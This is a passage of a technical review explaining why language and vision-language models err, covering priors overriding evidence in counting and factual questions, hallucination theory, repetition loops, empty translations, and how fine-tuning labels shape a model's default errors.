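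The prior for the cipher task was measured by asking the model to guess the decoded word before it was shown the coded text, and recording the scores it gave to the first tokens of a set of seven-letter words. This directly measures the model's default output for the task. That default may differ from word frequencies in the training text, because the instructions describe a cipher and the model may favor certain kinds of word in such puzzles.

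They then gave the model 10,000 actual cipher questions. At each of its 32 layers, they applied the model's final output step to the internal state, as if no layers remained. This gave a ranking of possible answers, which they compared with the ranking from the guesses. Most layers followed the prior either on nearly all questions or on almost none. The prior's influence is therefore easier to detect in some layers than in others, although a correlation doesn't prove that those layers cause the errors.

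Zhang and colleagues next tried two ways to get better answers from the same model. One was to add "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. The other was fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, on either the whole model or a single layer. The fine-tuning examples and the test had no answers in common, so a model tested on a sequence of 43 letters had not been fine-tuned on the answer 43.

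| Task | Original accuracy | With the added instruction | Whole model fine-tuned | Best single layer fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 11.5% | 49.2% | 37.5% | 72.3% |
| Decoding the cipher | 31.9% | 34.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Forming acronyms | 12.8% | 46.3% | 97.5% | 99.9% |

Accuracy more than quadrupled, even though the added instruction contains no information about how to count. A model that merely avoided round numbers would seldom give the right one, so Llama 3 must have had information about the length that it wasn't using without the instruction. The instruction made little difference on the cipher task, and the experiment doesn't show why.

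The fine-tuning results are more impressive but harder to interpret, because the model went through 2,000 to 8,000 examples 50 times and could have learned to do the tasks better instead of learning to use an ability it already had. To check this, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on two tasks where the prior should matter little, multiplying three-digit numbers and writing a letter a given number of times. Accuracy improved much less on these. Multiplication may be harder to learn, but writing a given number of letters is a fair comparison with counting them. After fine-tuning, counting accuracy also no longer peaked at multiples of ten and instead fell steadily with length.

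Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the prior directly by suppressing the component of the model's internal state that corresponds to how common each token is. This didn't work. The model then got 19.8% of the counts right but only 6.7% of the acronyms.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) found something similar with factual questions. They studied cases in open models with up to 14 billion parameters where the first token of the right answer was detectable in the middle layers but another token won. They split the final gap between the two tokens into a baseline, which is partly due to how common the tokens are, and a part specific to the question. These correspond roughly to the prior and the evidence.

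Suppressing the frequency component changed which token won but rarely made the right token win. Raising the right token's support to the level typical of successful answers usually did, in most of the models. This suggests that the evidence for the right token was too weak, but the test isn't decisive, because raising its score would help regardless of what caused the error. Even after the first token was corrected, the full answer usually remained wrong.

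### Counting the legs of a three-legged bird

Prior and evidence are easier to separate in pictures than in text. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of familiar things so that the usual count was wrong. They gave birds a third leg, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed pieces from chessboards. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

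All five models answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. On the edited ones, their average accuracy was 17%, and only 2% on questions about animal legs. The familiar answer made up 75.7% of all their answers about the edited pictures, and roughly nine in ten of the wrong ones. GPT-5 and Grok-4 made similar errors.

The perfect scores on unedited pictures are weak evidence that the models can count, since a model could get them all right from memory. *CounterCount* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, notes that research on how these models count internally has used ordinary images, where the familiar number doesn't conflict with the picture. To look for the missing evidence, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders, and it got the number of legs right 95% of the time. This shows that an encoder can preserve information about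 the extra leg, but it isn't direct evidence about the five commercial models, because the test needs access to a model's internals.

To weaken the prior, they removed the background or otherwise made the surroundings less recognisable. The share of familiar answers fell from 76% to 35%, and accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. Adding the subject's name, such as "Adidas", to the picture reduced accuracy by 2 to 6 points. None of these changes altered the object itself, so the results are good evidence that recognising the subject leads the models to give the familiar number.

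However, the share of familiar answers fell about twice as much as accuracy rose, so many of the familiar answers must have been replaced by other wrong counts. The models had a strong prior, but they also had trouble counting, which the prior had partly hidden by producing the same wrong answer each time. Two models trained specifically to count, Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, had an average accuracy of 36% and gave the familiar answer less than half as often.

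Asking the models to rely only on details in the image helped very little, whereas a similar instruction improved Llama 3's counting. Longer reasoning steadily reduced the share of familiar answers, but accuracy without tools peaked at about 40% and then declined.

In one task, Vo and colleagues used a pattern that the models can't have learned in training. They drew grids in which the number of marks per cell increased regularly towards the centre, then changed one cell. Of the wrong answers about that cell, 56% fit the surrounding pattern. A model can get the expected answer from the input itself, so an error that looks like reliance on a prior doesn't always come from the training data.

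### Pairs of similar scientists

More recent models still choose wrong answers even when the question rules them out. Hu, Tong and colleagues introduced TrapQA, a set of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026). They started with 9,090 scientists who have Wikipedia pages and selected the pairs with the most similar profiles. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fits both scientists, then added a fact that rules one of them out. One question describes a theoretical physicist with honours that both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten received, then adds that this person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer is Witten.

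The models could not search the web and saw only the two names and the description. In separate conversations, Hu and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about each scientist, such as whether Einstein had received the prize. In another version of the test, they gave the models both scientists' full profiles.

| Model and setting | Wrong answers | Share of these where both separate questions were answered correctly | Wrong answers with profiles supplied |
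|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 60.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 36.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 55.1% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 45.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.5% | 78.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.1% | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 57.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 53.0% | 0% |

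Hu and colleagues conclude that many errors are failures to use available knowledge. The third column probably overstates this, because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose it knows one of the two facts and tosses a coin for the other. It is then as likely to get both questions right as to get only one right. For such coin-toss guessing in general, the number of errors made with real knowledge of both facts is

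(errors with both right) − (errors with one right) + (errors with neither right)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low thinking, this gives 424 − 266 + 9 = 167, or 24% of its 699 errors instead of 61%. For Gemini with low thinking, it gives 56%. For Claude with high thinking, it gives 66 − 107 + 9 = −32. A count can't be negative, so the assumption of coin-toss guessing probably doesn't hold there. Models may lean towards "yes" or "no" instead of guessing evenly, which can make the correction too large. But in most configurations, some errors with both facts available remain after the correction.

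Six of the eight configurations made no errors when given the profiles, which suggests that weak evidence is the main problem here. If the models had been so biased toward one name that clear evidence couldn't change the answer, they should still have chosen that name with the profiles provided. A model may produce a fact when asked about it directly but fail to retrieve it when a question requires comparing two people.

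The models also did not generally favour the more famous scientist. Hu and colleagues measured fame by the length, page views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, yet every configuration made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 with high thinking got 8.2% of them wrong, compared with 13.5% of the rest.

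Hu and colleagues suggest that the models follow more specific associations, such as one between a person and an award. A simpler possibility is that models have learned more facts about famous people and can rule them out more easily. In support of this, all eight configurations made more errors when they had missed the fact that excludes the wrong scientist than when they had missed the fact about the right one.

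All eight configurations got the same ten questions wrong, which would be extremely unlikely if their errors were independent. Shared associations could cause this, but so could mistakes in the answer key.

### Everyday questions with a tempting answer

The scientist questions required the model to recall the deciding facts. TrapQA also includes 500 everyday questions in which the situation described determines the answer. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Models often recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there.

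The test questions are built around common word associations from a large collection of people's responses to cue words. In one question, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brake battery, and the wrong answer is to walk over without the trailer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 16.2% of the questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 3.6% and DeepSeek V3.2 Chat 36.4%.

These errors are closer to a familiar answer overriding clear input, because the model doesn't have to recall an obscure fact. But it still has to infer that the brake check requires the trailer. If it doesn't, the evidence against walking is weak, even though the question contains the necessary information.

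### A theorem that leaves out the evidence

Hu and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They describe a model as choosing between two paths, each consisting of a cue in the prompt and a way of responding to it. The shortcut leads to the wrong answer and is more frequent in the training data than the correct path. If π is the frequency of a path, their theorem states that approximately

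P(wrong | prompt) / P(right | prompt) ≥ [π(shortcut) / π(correct path)] × [P(wrong | prompt, shortcut) / P(right | prompt, correct path)] ≥ 1

The wrong answer wins because both ratios on the right are at least 1. The first is at least 1 by their definition of a shortcut, and the second because they assume that the shortcut leads to its answer at least as reliably as the correct path does.

Bayes' rule also includes a factor for how strongly the prompt favours one path over the other. The theorem sets this factor to 1 by assuming that the prompt doesn't change the odds between them. Suppose the shortcut is 50 times as frequent as the correct path, but the prompt favours the correct path by 1,000 to 1. If the paths are equally reliable, the right answer is 20 times as probable as the wrong one under Bayes' rule, but the wrong answer is 50 times as probable as the right one under the theorem.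 Because the theorem treats a clear prompt as uninformative, it can't explain why a prior would win against clear evidence.

Hu and colleagues say that the assumption fits candidates that rarely appeared together in training, so the model never learned to tell them apart from context. But they chose pairs of similar scientists, who probably often appear in the same articles and lists of prizewinners.

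A more realistic, extended version in their appendix lets the prompt raise or lower the weight of each path by up to a factor of B. The shortcut is then certain to outweigh the correct path if it is more than B² times as frequent, which is more than 100 times when B = 10. This is a consistent account of how a strong prior can outweigh limited evidence, but testing it requires values for the frequencies and B.

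Hu and colleagues didn't measure how often each association occurs in the training data, and they acknowledge that they can't show that frequency is the only cause of the errors. The companies behind the tested models don't publish their training data. Researchers could repeat the test on a model with public data, such as OLMo, to count each association and check whether the more frequent one predicts the wrong answer.

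### Why models guess instead of abstaining

A model that is unsure could also say that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary training leads to plausible falsehoods even if every statement in the training data is true. Their argument compares writing a correct statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the second task if one counts a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that

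error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of wrong judgements) − (number of valid answers / number of wrong answers) − δ

The error rate is the total probability that the model gives to false statements. Half of the statements to be judged are true, and the other half are false ones chosen at random. In the version for questions, the fraction uses the largest number of valid answers and the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the data at the threshold, and standard training tends to make it small.

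Birthdays are a good example because nothing else about a person reveals the date. If the date was absent from the training data, the model can't tell the true one from the 364 false ones. The number of facts it has never seen is hard to count, but it can be estimated from the number it has seen only once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training on text.

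Later training could teach the model to abstain, but "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten benchmarks it examined mainly score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. The paper proposes telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one gains 1, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

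This theory explains why a model gives a false date, but not which one. A model that spread 40% of its probability over 364 wrong dates would have the same error rate as one that put all 40% on 1 January. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. In their model of arbitrary facts, every date is equally likely to be correct, so there is no reason to prefer a familiar one. Right-or-wrong scoring rewards giving the most probable answer, but the prior and the evidence determine which answer that is.

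"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that when DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1 in all ten trials. The paper attributes this to a model poorly suited to the task, partly because it receives the word as pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out first, got the right answer. Poor access to the letters explains why DeepSeek-V3 miscounted, but a preference for common numbers doesn't obviously explain why it chose 2 or 3, since 1 is common too.

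## Loops, copies and empty outputs that do not resemble the corpus

Some errors look like almost nothing in the training data. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. When they gave the model part of a description of a lunar crater and used greedy decoding, it soon wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" over and over. The sentence itself would fit in an encyclopedia, but in Wikitext-103 a sentence directly repeats the one before it only 0.02% of the time.

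Other systems copy the source unchanged or stop before writing anything. In all these cases, the form of the error seems to come from somewhere other than the corpus.

### How a loop feeds itself

To see why the model got stuck, Xu, Liu and colleagues put up to 100 copies of a sentence in its context and recorded the probability of each token in the next copy. After one copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability rose with further copies, then levelled off. Even strings of random words showed the effect, but it was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with. In an example from *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

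Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, express the survival of a loop as a product:

p(m more copies) = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₘ

Each Q is the probability of writing one more complete copy, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the copy's tokens. Here is an invented example for a sentence of ten tokens.

| Copies already written | Probability of each token in the next copy | Probability of the whole next copy |
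|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 4 or more | 0.999 | 0.99 |

A decoder that samples tokens from these probabilities has a 6% chance of getting from one copy to five. After five copies, it has a 64% chance of writing another 45. If the probability of each token had stayed at 0.8, the chance of getting from one copy to fifty would be about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Greedy decoding would never leave this loop, because the next token of the sentence is always the most probable one.

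Many systems use a compromise called top-p sampling. It keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set threshold, such as 90%, and draws only from those. Once the token that continues the loop reaches 90% by itself, it is the only token the decoder can draw. In the example, this happens after the second copy.

Chen and Wang gave eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters passages repeated up to 200 times. With top-p at 90%, the decoder had no token available that would stop it repeating the passage during the last ten repetitions in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. When the decoder could draw from all tokens, it was always possible to stop repeating the passage.

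The effect can be too small to matter, however. Chen and Wang had two models each write 360 structured outputs, such as tables and lists, at different temperature settings. A temperature below 1 makes probable tokens even more likely.

| Decoding | Qwen3-4B outputs that looped to the length limit | Llama-3.1-8B outputs that looped to the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings, with top-p | 59 | 54 |
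| Temperature 0.6, all tokens allowed | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, all tokens allowed | 24 | 0 |

The models and their training data were the same in every row, so the differences must come from the decoding. Qwen3-4B still looped at temperature 1, which means the decoding rule isn't the only cause of looping.

### The phrase and the repeating

The corpus influences which words a model repeats. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studied speech models that listen and talk at the same time. In loops, they mostly repeated short, frequent words such as "of", "you" and "yeah". But a loop can also take its words from the immediate context. The more times the researchers inserted "purple", a word that hadn't come up before, the more often the models went on to say it.

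Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, tried to separate the influence of the corpus from that of the network. The experiment used seven models from the Pythia and GPT-Neo families, all trained on the same corpus. Each model started from random pairs of tokens and always wrote the most probable next token, based on only the last two. In six of the seven, the most common end point was a line break. The Pythia models settled into repeating a single token in 37% to 80% of runs, while the GPT-Neo models did so in at most 5%.

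This suggests that the corpus influences where a model ends up, while some property of the network determines whether it stays there. However, a two-token memory is very unlike normal use, and Vera Zúñiga warns that adding nine tokens of earlier text can change the result.

Models may also learn to repeat themselves from their training data. Vera Zúñiga describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 on text sorted by how repetitive it was. GPT-2 produced more repetitive output when its training text was more repetitive.

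Very few looping examples in the training data may be enough to make a model get stuck in loops. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trained small models to find a path through a network of points. When one training example in 1,000 went back and forth endlessly, the probability of continuing a loop rose towards 1 as the model repeated itself. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

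Bayes' rule helps to explain this. Suppose that 0.1% of documents repeat one sentence indefinitely, while an ordinary document repeats its last sentence 1% of the time. After two repetitions, the odds that the document is one of the repetitive ones are

(0.001 / 0.999) × (1 / 0.01)² ≈ 10 to 1

A model that has learned these frequencies should assign a probability of about 91% to another copy. This would be a good prediction if a person had written the first few copies, but the model generated them. This resembles exposure bias in translation, where a decoder trained on correct text continues from its own mistakes as if they were correct. Each step of a loop can therefore follow the statistics of the corpus even when the whole text is unlike almost anything in it.

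Training can also weaken the effect. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained their model on artificial documents that repeated a sentence, teaching it to give each new copy a lower probability than the last. The model then repeated itself much less and was no worse at predicting ordinary text.

### From invention to repetition

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but not why a model starts repeating itself. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, propose that models fall back on repetition when they run out of knowledge. They asked models for lists of 25 items when far fewer existed, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. They counted an item as a hallucination if it was false and hadn't appeared earlier in the list. This differs from defining hallucination as text that the input doesn't support.

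The models usually gave correct answers first, then false ones, and finally repeated items they had already listed. In longer texts such as biographies, Ivgi and colleagues found an intermediate stage they call degenerate text, where a model rephrases earlier statements or varies a fixed pattern. They conclude that as uncertainty grows, models move from inventing facts to degenerate text and then to exact repetition.

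Part of this order is unavoidable, because a model can't repeat an item before listing it. The study also didn't measure uncertainty directly, but assumed that it grows as the true answers run out. Comparisons between models provide further support, since smaller models and those with less training mostly repeated themselves, while stronger ones invented more. When Ivgi and colleagues asked about people who don't exist, about 15% of the answers from Pythia models with under a billion parameters were false items, compared with over 30% from larger ones.

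Raising the temperature made Pythia-12B repeat itself less, but it also made the model invent more and give fewer correct answers. Changing the decoding can therefore replace repetition with invented content that looks more like the corpus. Ivgi and colleagues also looked for exact copies of training text as another possible fallback and found none.

Pipis and colleagues suggest why a lack of knowledge would lead to repetition. In their path-finding task, the training examples moved towards the goal 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. At one junction with five paths, the model couldn't learn which was right. If it divides the 70% equally, each path gets 14%, so returning to the start becomes the most probable single step. Greedy decoding then returns to the start repeatedly, although the training examples usually moved forward. The trained model reached the goal in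 only 5% of cases with greedy decoding, whereas choosing a path at random would succeed in 20%.

### Loops in translation by language models

In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) used ALMA-7B-R, a translation model built on Llama 2, to translate about half a million English news sentences into each of five languages. They counted a translation as a hallucination if an automatic measure scored its meaning as very different from the source's. They report that 60% to 80% of the hallucinations were oscillatory. The figures for individual languages range from 58% for Icelandic to 86% for Chinese.

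Hallucinations of any kind were rare, at 0.127% of translations, so only about one translation in a thousand contained a loop. Chinese accounted for 2,192 of the 2,994 hallucinations. A training corpus that pairs the same source with many different targets can also cause loops, but the study didn't investigate what caused the ones it found.

The model could usually produce a better translation. For each sentence that had led to a hallucination, the researchers generated 40 alternatives at random and chose the one closest in meaning to the source. With the best settings, 99.6% of the chosen translations were not hallucinations by the researchers' automatic measure. This figure covers all hallucinations, not just loops, but it suggests that many depend on which words the decoder happens to pick.

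### Repetition in current models

Loops are still common in small open models, especially in structured outputs and long reasoning. With the recommended settings, Chen and Wang found loops in 21% of Qwen3-4B's structured outputs and 0% of its prose, and in 16% of Llama-3.1-8B's structured outputs and 7% of its prose.

Pipis and colleagues tested reasoning models on competition mathematics, using greedy decoding. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained on the outputs of QwQ-32B, but it looped in 30% of its answers while QwQ-32B looped in only 4%, so it can't simply have copied its rate of looping from its training data.

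The strongest models loop much less. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found no loops from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.1 on two standard benchmarks. On 700 tasks designed to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, these models looped in about 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 15% to 62% for open reasoning models. Both commercial models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

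Larger open models can also write long texts without looping. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked nine of them for texts of at least 2,000 words. At temperature 1, between 90% and 93% of the texts were coherent and didn't end in a loop.

Remedies applied during decoding can cause other strange errors. At temperature 2, top-p typically left about 90,000 tokens to choose from instead of two, and the models in another of Roush and colleagues' tests wrote word salad from the first paragraph. A repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens already used, can damage ordinary phrases. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that a strong penalty turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". The model's training makes only the first four words likely.

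### Copied source text

When a translation model returns the source unchanged, the words come from the input. Some of the hallucinations that Agarwal and colleagues caused with a single extra token likewise left much of the text in the source language. The training data could still influence when a model copies, since correct translations keep names, numbers and web addresses, and faulty pairs can contain untranslated text.

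When a large language model translates, the source and the translation are part of the same text. The tendency to continue earlier patterns, which sustains loops, might therefore also make the model copy its source. This could explain why Tower sometimes copied an example translation from its prompt.

### Empty translations

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found, in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, that translation models often gave their highest probability to an empty output. They developed a search guaranteed to find the most probable translation. Adding a token always lowers the probability of a sentence, so the search could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with an English-to-German model.

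| Search method | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, beam size 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

Standard decoding methods worked well only because they failed to find the most probable translation. Suppose the model gives each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 0.7, and gives ending immediately a probability of 0.001. The whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, so the empty output is more probable. Greedy decoding avoids the empty output because it compares only the options for the next token, and the first word's 0.7 is higher than 0.001. Longer translations tend to have even lower probabilities because more factors are multiplied, and for sources of more than 40 tokens the most probable translation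 was almost always empty.

Forbidding very short translations didn't solve the problem, because the search then tended to return translations only slightly longer than the minimum. Dividing the log probability by the length did produce translations of about the right length. A larger and better model still assigned the highest probability to the empty output for 25.8% of the sentences.

Empty outputs are an exception to the idea that a model defaults to its most common training text, since a translation corpus contains few or no empty translations. The corpus may still contribute indirectly. Stahlberg and Byrne mention earlier suggestions that noisy training data is partly responsible. If a corpus offers many possible translations for a sentence, including wrong ones, the model must divide its probability among them, and even a tiny probability of stopping immediately can exceed that of any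 single translation.

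## How far the content of an error can be predicted

Predictions about a model's errors can be more or less specific. For example, a medical translation model turned a line of the Koran into "Do not drive or use machines." Its training data would have justified predicting, before the model was run on the Koran, that it would often hallucinate. The data would also have justified predicting the type of error, such as a fluent sentence unrelated to its source, or the topic and style, such as a warning from a drug leaflet, but not the exact words.

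A good forecast of how often a model errs, what its errors contain, or which inputs trigger them doesn't guarantee a good forecast of the others. Whisper writes text for about 40% of recordings without speech, but you can't tell from that figure whether it writes the same sentence each time or a thousand different ones. Someone who knows that "thanks for watching" will recur may still not know which recording will trigger it.

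### Whether a model will err, and in what way

Many measures that identify hallucinated translations need the finished translation, so they detect errors instead of predicting them. A prediction can use only the training data, the input and the model's internal state before it writes. Simple facts about the input already help, such as whether a text belongs to the field a translation model was trained on, or how long a recording given to Whisper is. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 recordings without speech to fixed lengths, and Whisper wrote text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds, 27% at twenty and 62% at thirty.

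Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, tried to predict error rates from the training data. They studied questions where a common association wins over a rarer one, as when a model names Kim Jong Un as a famous singer in North Korea. They trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of random tokens. The statements came in pairs that shared most of their tokens but had different answers, and one answer occurred between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. The measure of error was

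R = p(common answer | question about the rarer fact) / p(common answer | question about the common fact)

R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of P, the ratio of the two frequencies:

R = α × log(P / P₀)

The constants α and P₀ come from fitting the line to the results. If R is 20% at a ratio of 5 to 1 and 40% at 25 to 1, the formula predicts 60% at 125 to 1. The prediction would exceed 100% at ratios above 3,125 to 1, so the formula can hold only over a limited range. Formulas with the same form described the effects of model size and of the question's length relative to the part that distinguishes it from its pair.

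Zhang, Li and colleagues then used these lines to forecast the error rates of other models, which they fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary language. The forecasts were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, which would be the error in forecasting 46% when the actual rate was 50%. The result is impressive, but it depends on knowing exactly how often each fact occurs. Ordinary text can state a fact in many ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't count these precisely.

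In this experiment, anyone who can predict when a model will make an error can also predict its wrong answer, because that answer is always the more common of two. This rule is less reliable outside the experiment. In the TrapQA questions about similar scientists, models had no general tendency to choose the more famous candidate.

The type of error is predictable mainly when researchers control its cause. Raunak and colleagues could make a translation model loop or copy training sentences by choosing how faulty sentence pairs repeated in its training data. With an ordinary model, the input is a weaker guide to the type of error. Loops made up 21% of Whisper's hallucinations for animal sounds, compared with 10% to 12% for other kinds of sound, possibly because people write a dog's barking as "woof woof".

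### Relabelling the unfamiliar examples

The strongest evidence that training causes particular errors comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Some of the examples that developers use to fine-tune a language model involve facts that it didn't learn from its earlier training text. Kang, Wallace and colleagues proposed that the model can't connect such questions to their answers, so it learns a blind guess that suits all of them:

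blind guess = the distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples

This is an optimal constant solution for the unfamiliar examples alone. If the model defaults to it, changing the answers to those examples should change the model's responses to other unfamiliar questions.

They tested this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, which is multiple choice, and TriviaQA, which asks for short answers. They measured how unfamiliar a TriviaQA question was by having the original model answer it 12 times and counting the wrong answers. For MMLU, they used the probability that the original model gave to the correct letter. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on data that differed only in the answers attached to certain examples.

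| Fine-tuning examples | Response as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| MMLU, answers to unfamiliar questions spread evenly over A, B, C and D | Approached an even spread over the four letters |
| MMLU, answers to unfamiliar questions half B and half C | Approached half B and half C |
| TriviaQA, correct answers throughout | More and more wrong answers |
| TriviaQA, "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions | More and more "I don't know" |
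| TriviaQA, equally many "I don't know" labels placed at random | Use of "I don't know" did not depend on familiarity |

The last row is a control. Both models learned from the same number of "I don't know" answers, but only the model that saw them with unfamiliar questions learned when to use them. The MMLU result leads to the same conclusion. If half of the fine-tuning examples were unfamiliar, B and C would each make up 37.5% of all the answers, and A and D would each make up 12.5%. The model instead moved towards 50% each for B and C, so its default followed the unfamiliar examples rather than the overall frequencies. This supports the idea that Whisper could learn particular captions for silence even if they were rare elsewhere.

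The same thing happened with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it the right ones. In one version, a correct answer earned 2 points, and both a wrong answer and abstaining lost 3. In another, abstaining earned 0. A random guess among four letters is worth

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 points

As the questions became less familiar, the models trained with the first reward, which favors guessing over abstaining, guessed more. Those trained with the second, which favors abstaining, abstained more.

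How precisely we can predict an error depends on the answers in the training examples. If the unfamiliar examples are labeled "I don't know", we can predict the model's exact words. If they are labeled B or C, we can predict how often the model will give each answer. If they are labeled with their correct answers, which all differ, we can predict only that the model will invent an answer of the right kind, not which one.

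Kang, Wallace and colleagues also used the result to reduce false statements in biographies and in plot summaries of films and books. A model can usually get some of the facts in a biography right, and answering "I don't know" would leave those out. They therefore used reinforcement learning with a reward of 2 points for each true fact and a penalty of 3 for each false one. Checking every fact during training would have been slow and expensive, so a second model, called a reward model, estimated the scores.

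The reward model also has a default score for unfamiliar material. If the unfamiliar texts in its training data had high scores, it will tend to give high scores to invented claims it can't check. The researchers avoided this by training it on texts written by Llama 2 7B itself. Llama made many mistakes when it wrote about unfamiliar things, so the reward model learned to associate unfamiliar material with low scores.

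| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on texts by GPT-3.5 | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama's own texts | 64% | 80% |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, the ordinary model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model in the last row correctly said that the show featured puppets, but called it a series of short films rather than a television series.

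Each of these models learned one task, and the test questions resembled the fine-tuning questions. A general chatbot learns from many kinds of examples, so it could have many defaults. Kang, Wallace and colleagues point out that their explanation covers entirely unfamiliar questions better than the many that are partly familiar to a model.

### A new word that turns up elsewhere

Researchers in another experiment predicted which words would intrude on unrelated answers. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025), language models learned odd passages one at a time. One passage about hurricanes ended with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model said that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion". It also used "vermilion" to describe sand and human skin.

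The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 passages around 12 keywords, which were colours, places, jobs and foods. The passages ranged from true statements to randomly shuffled words. During training, each passage replaced one of the eight texts in a batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row. The researchers then measured how much more probable the keyword had become after unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is":

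priming score = average over the openings of [p(keyword | opening) after training / p(keyword | opening) before training]

Of the eight properties compared, the keyword's probability in its own passage before training best predicted whether the word would later intrude on other answers. Keywords that the model gave a probability below about one in a thousand tended to intrude, while those above that level seldom did. The relationship held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. In a test that included the passage in only one of every 20 batches, the relationship appeared after three presentations.

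To test whether the low probability was the cause, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues rewrote the four passages with the strongest effect for each keyword. The new versions led up to the surprising word in smaller steps, which made it more probable. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, although the models still learned the original passages. Rewriting a passage changes more than the probability of one word, but simple paraphrases reduced the score less.

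The reason for the effect is unclear. Learning a surprising word requires a larger change in the model than learning an expected one, because the word's probability must rise from perhaps 10⁻⁵ to nearly 1, and this change might spill over into other contexts. In PaLM 2, the intrusions did grow as the model memorised the passage, but the two were not linked in this way in Gemma and Llama.

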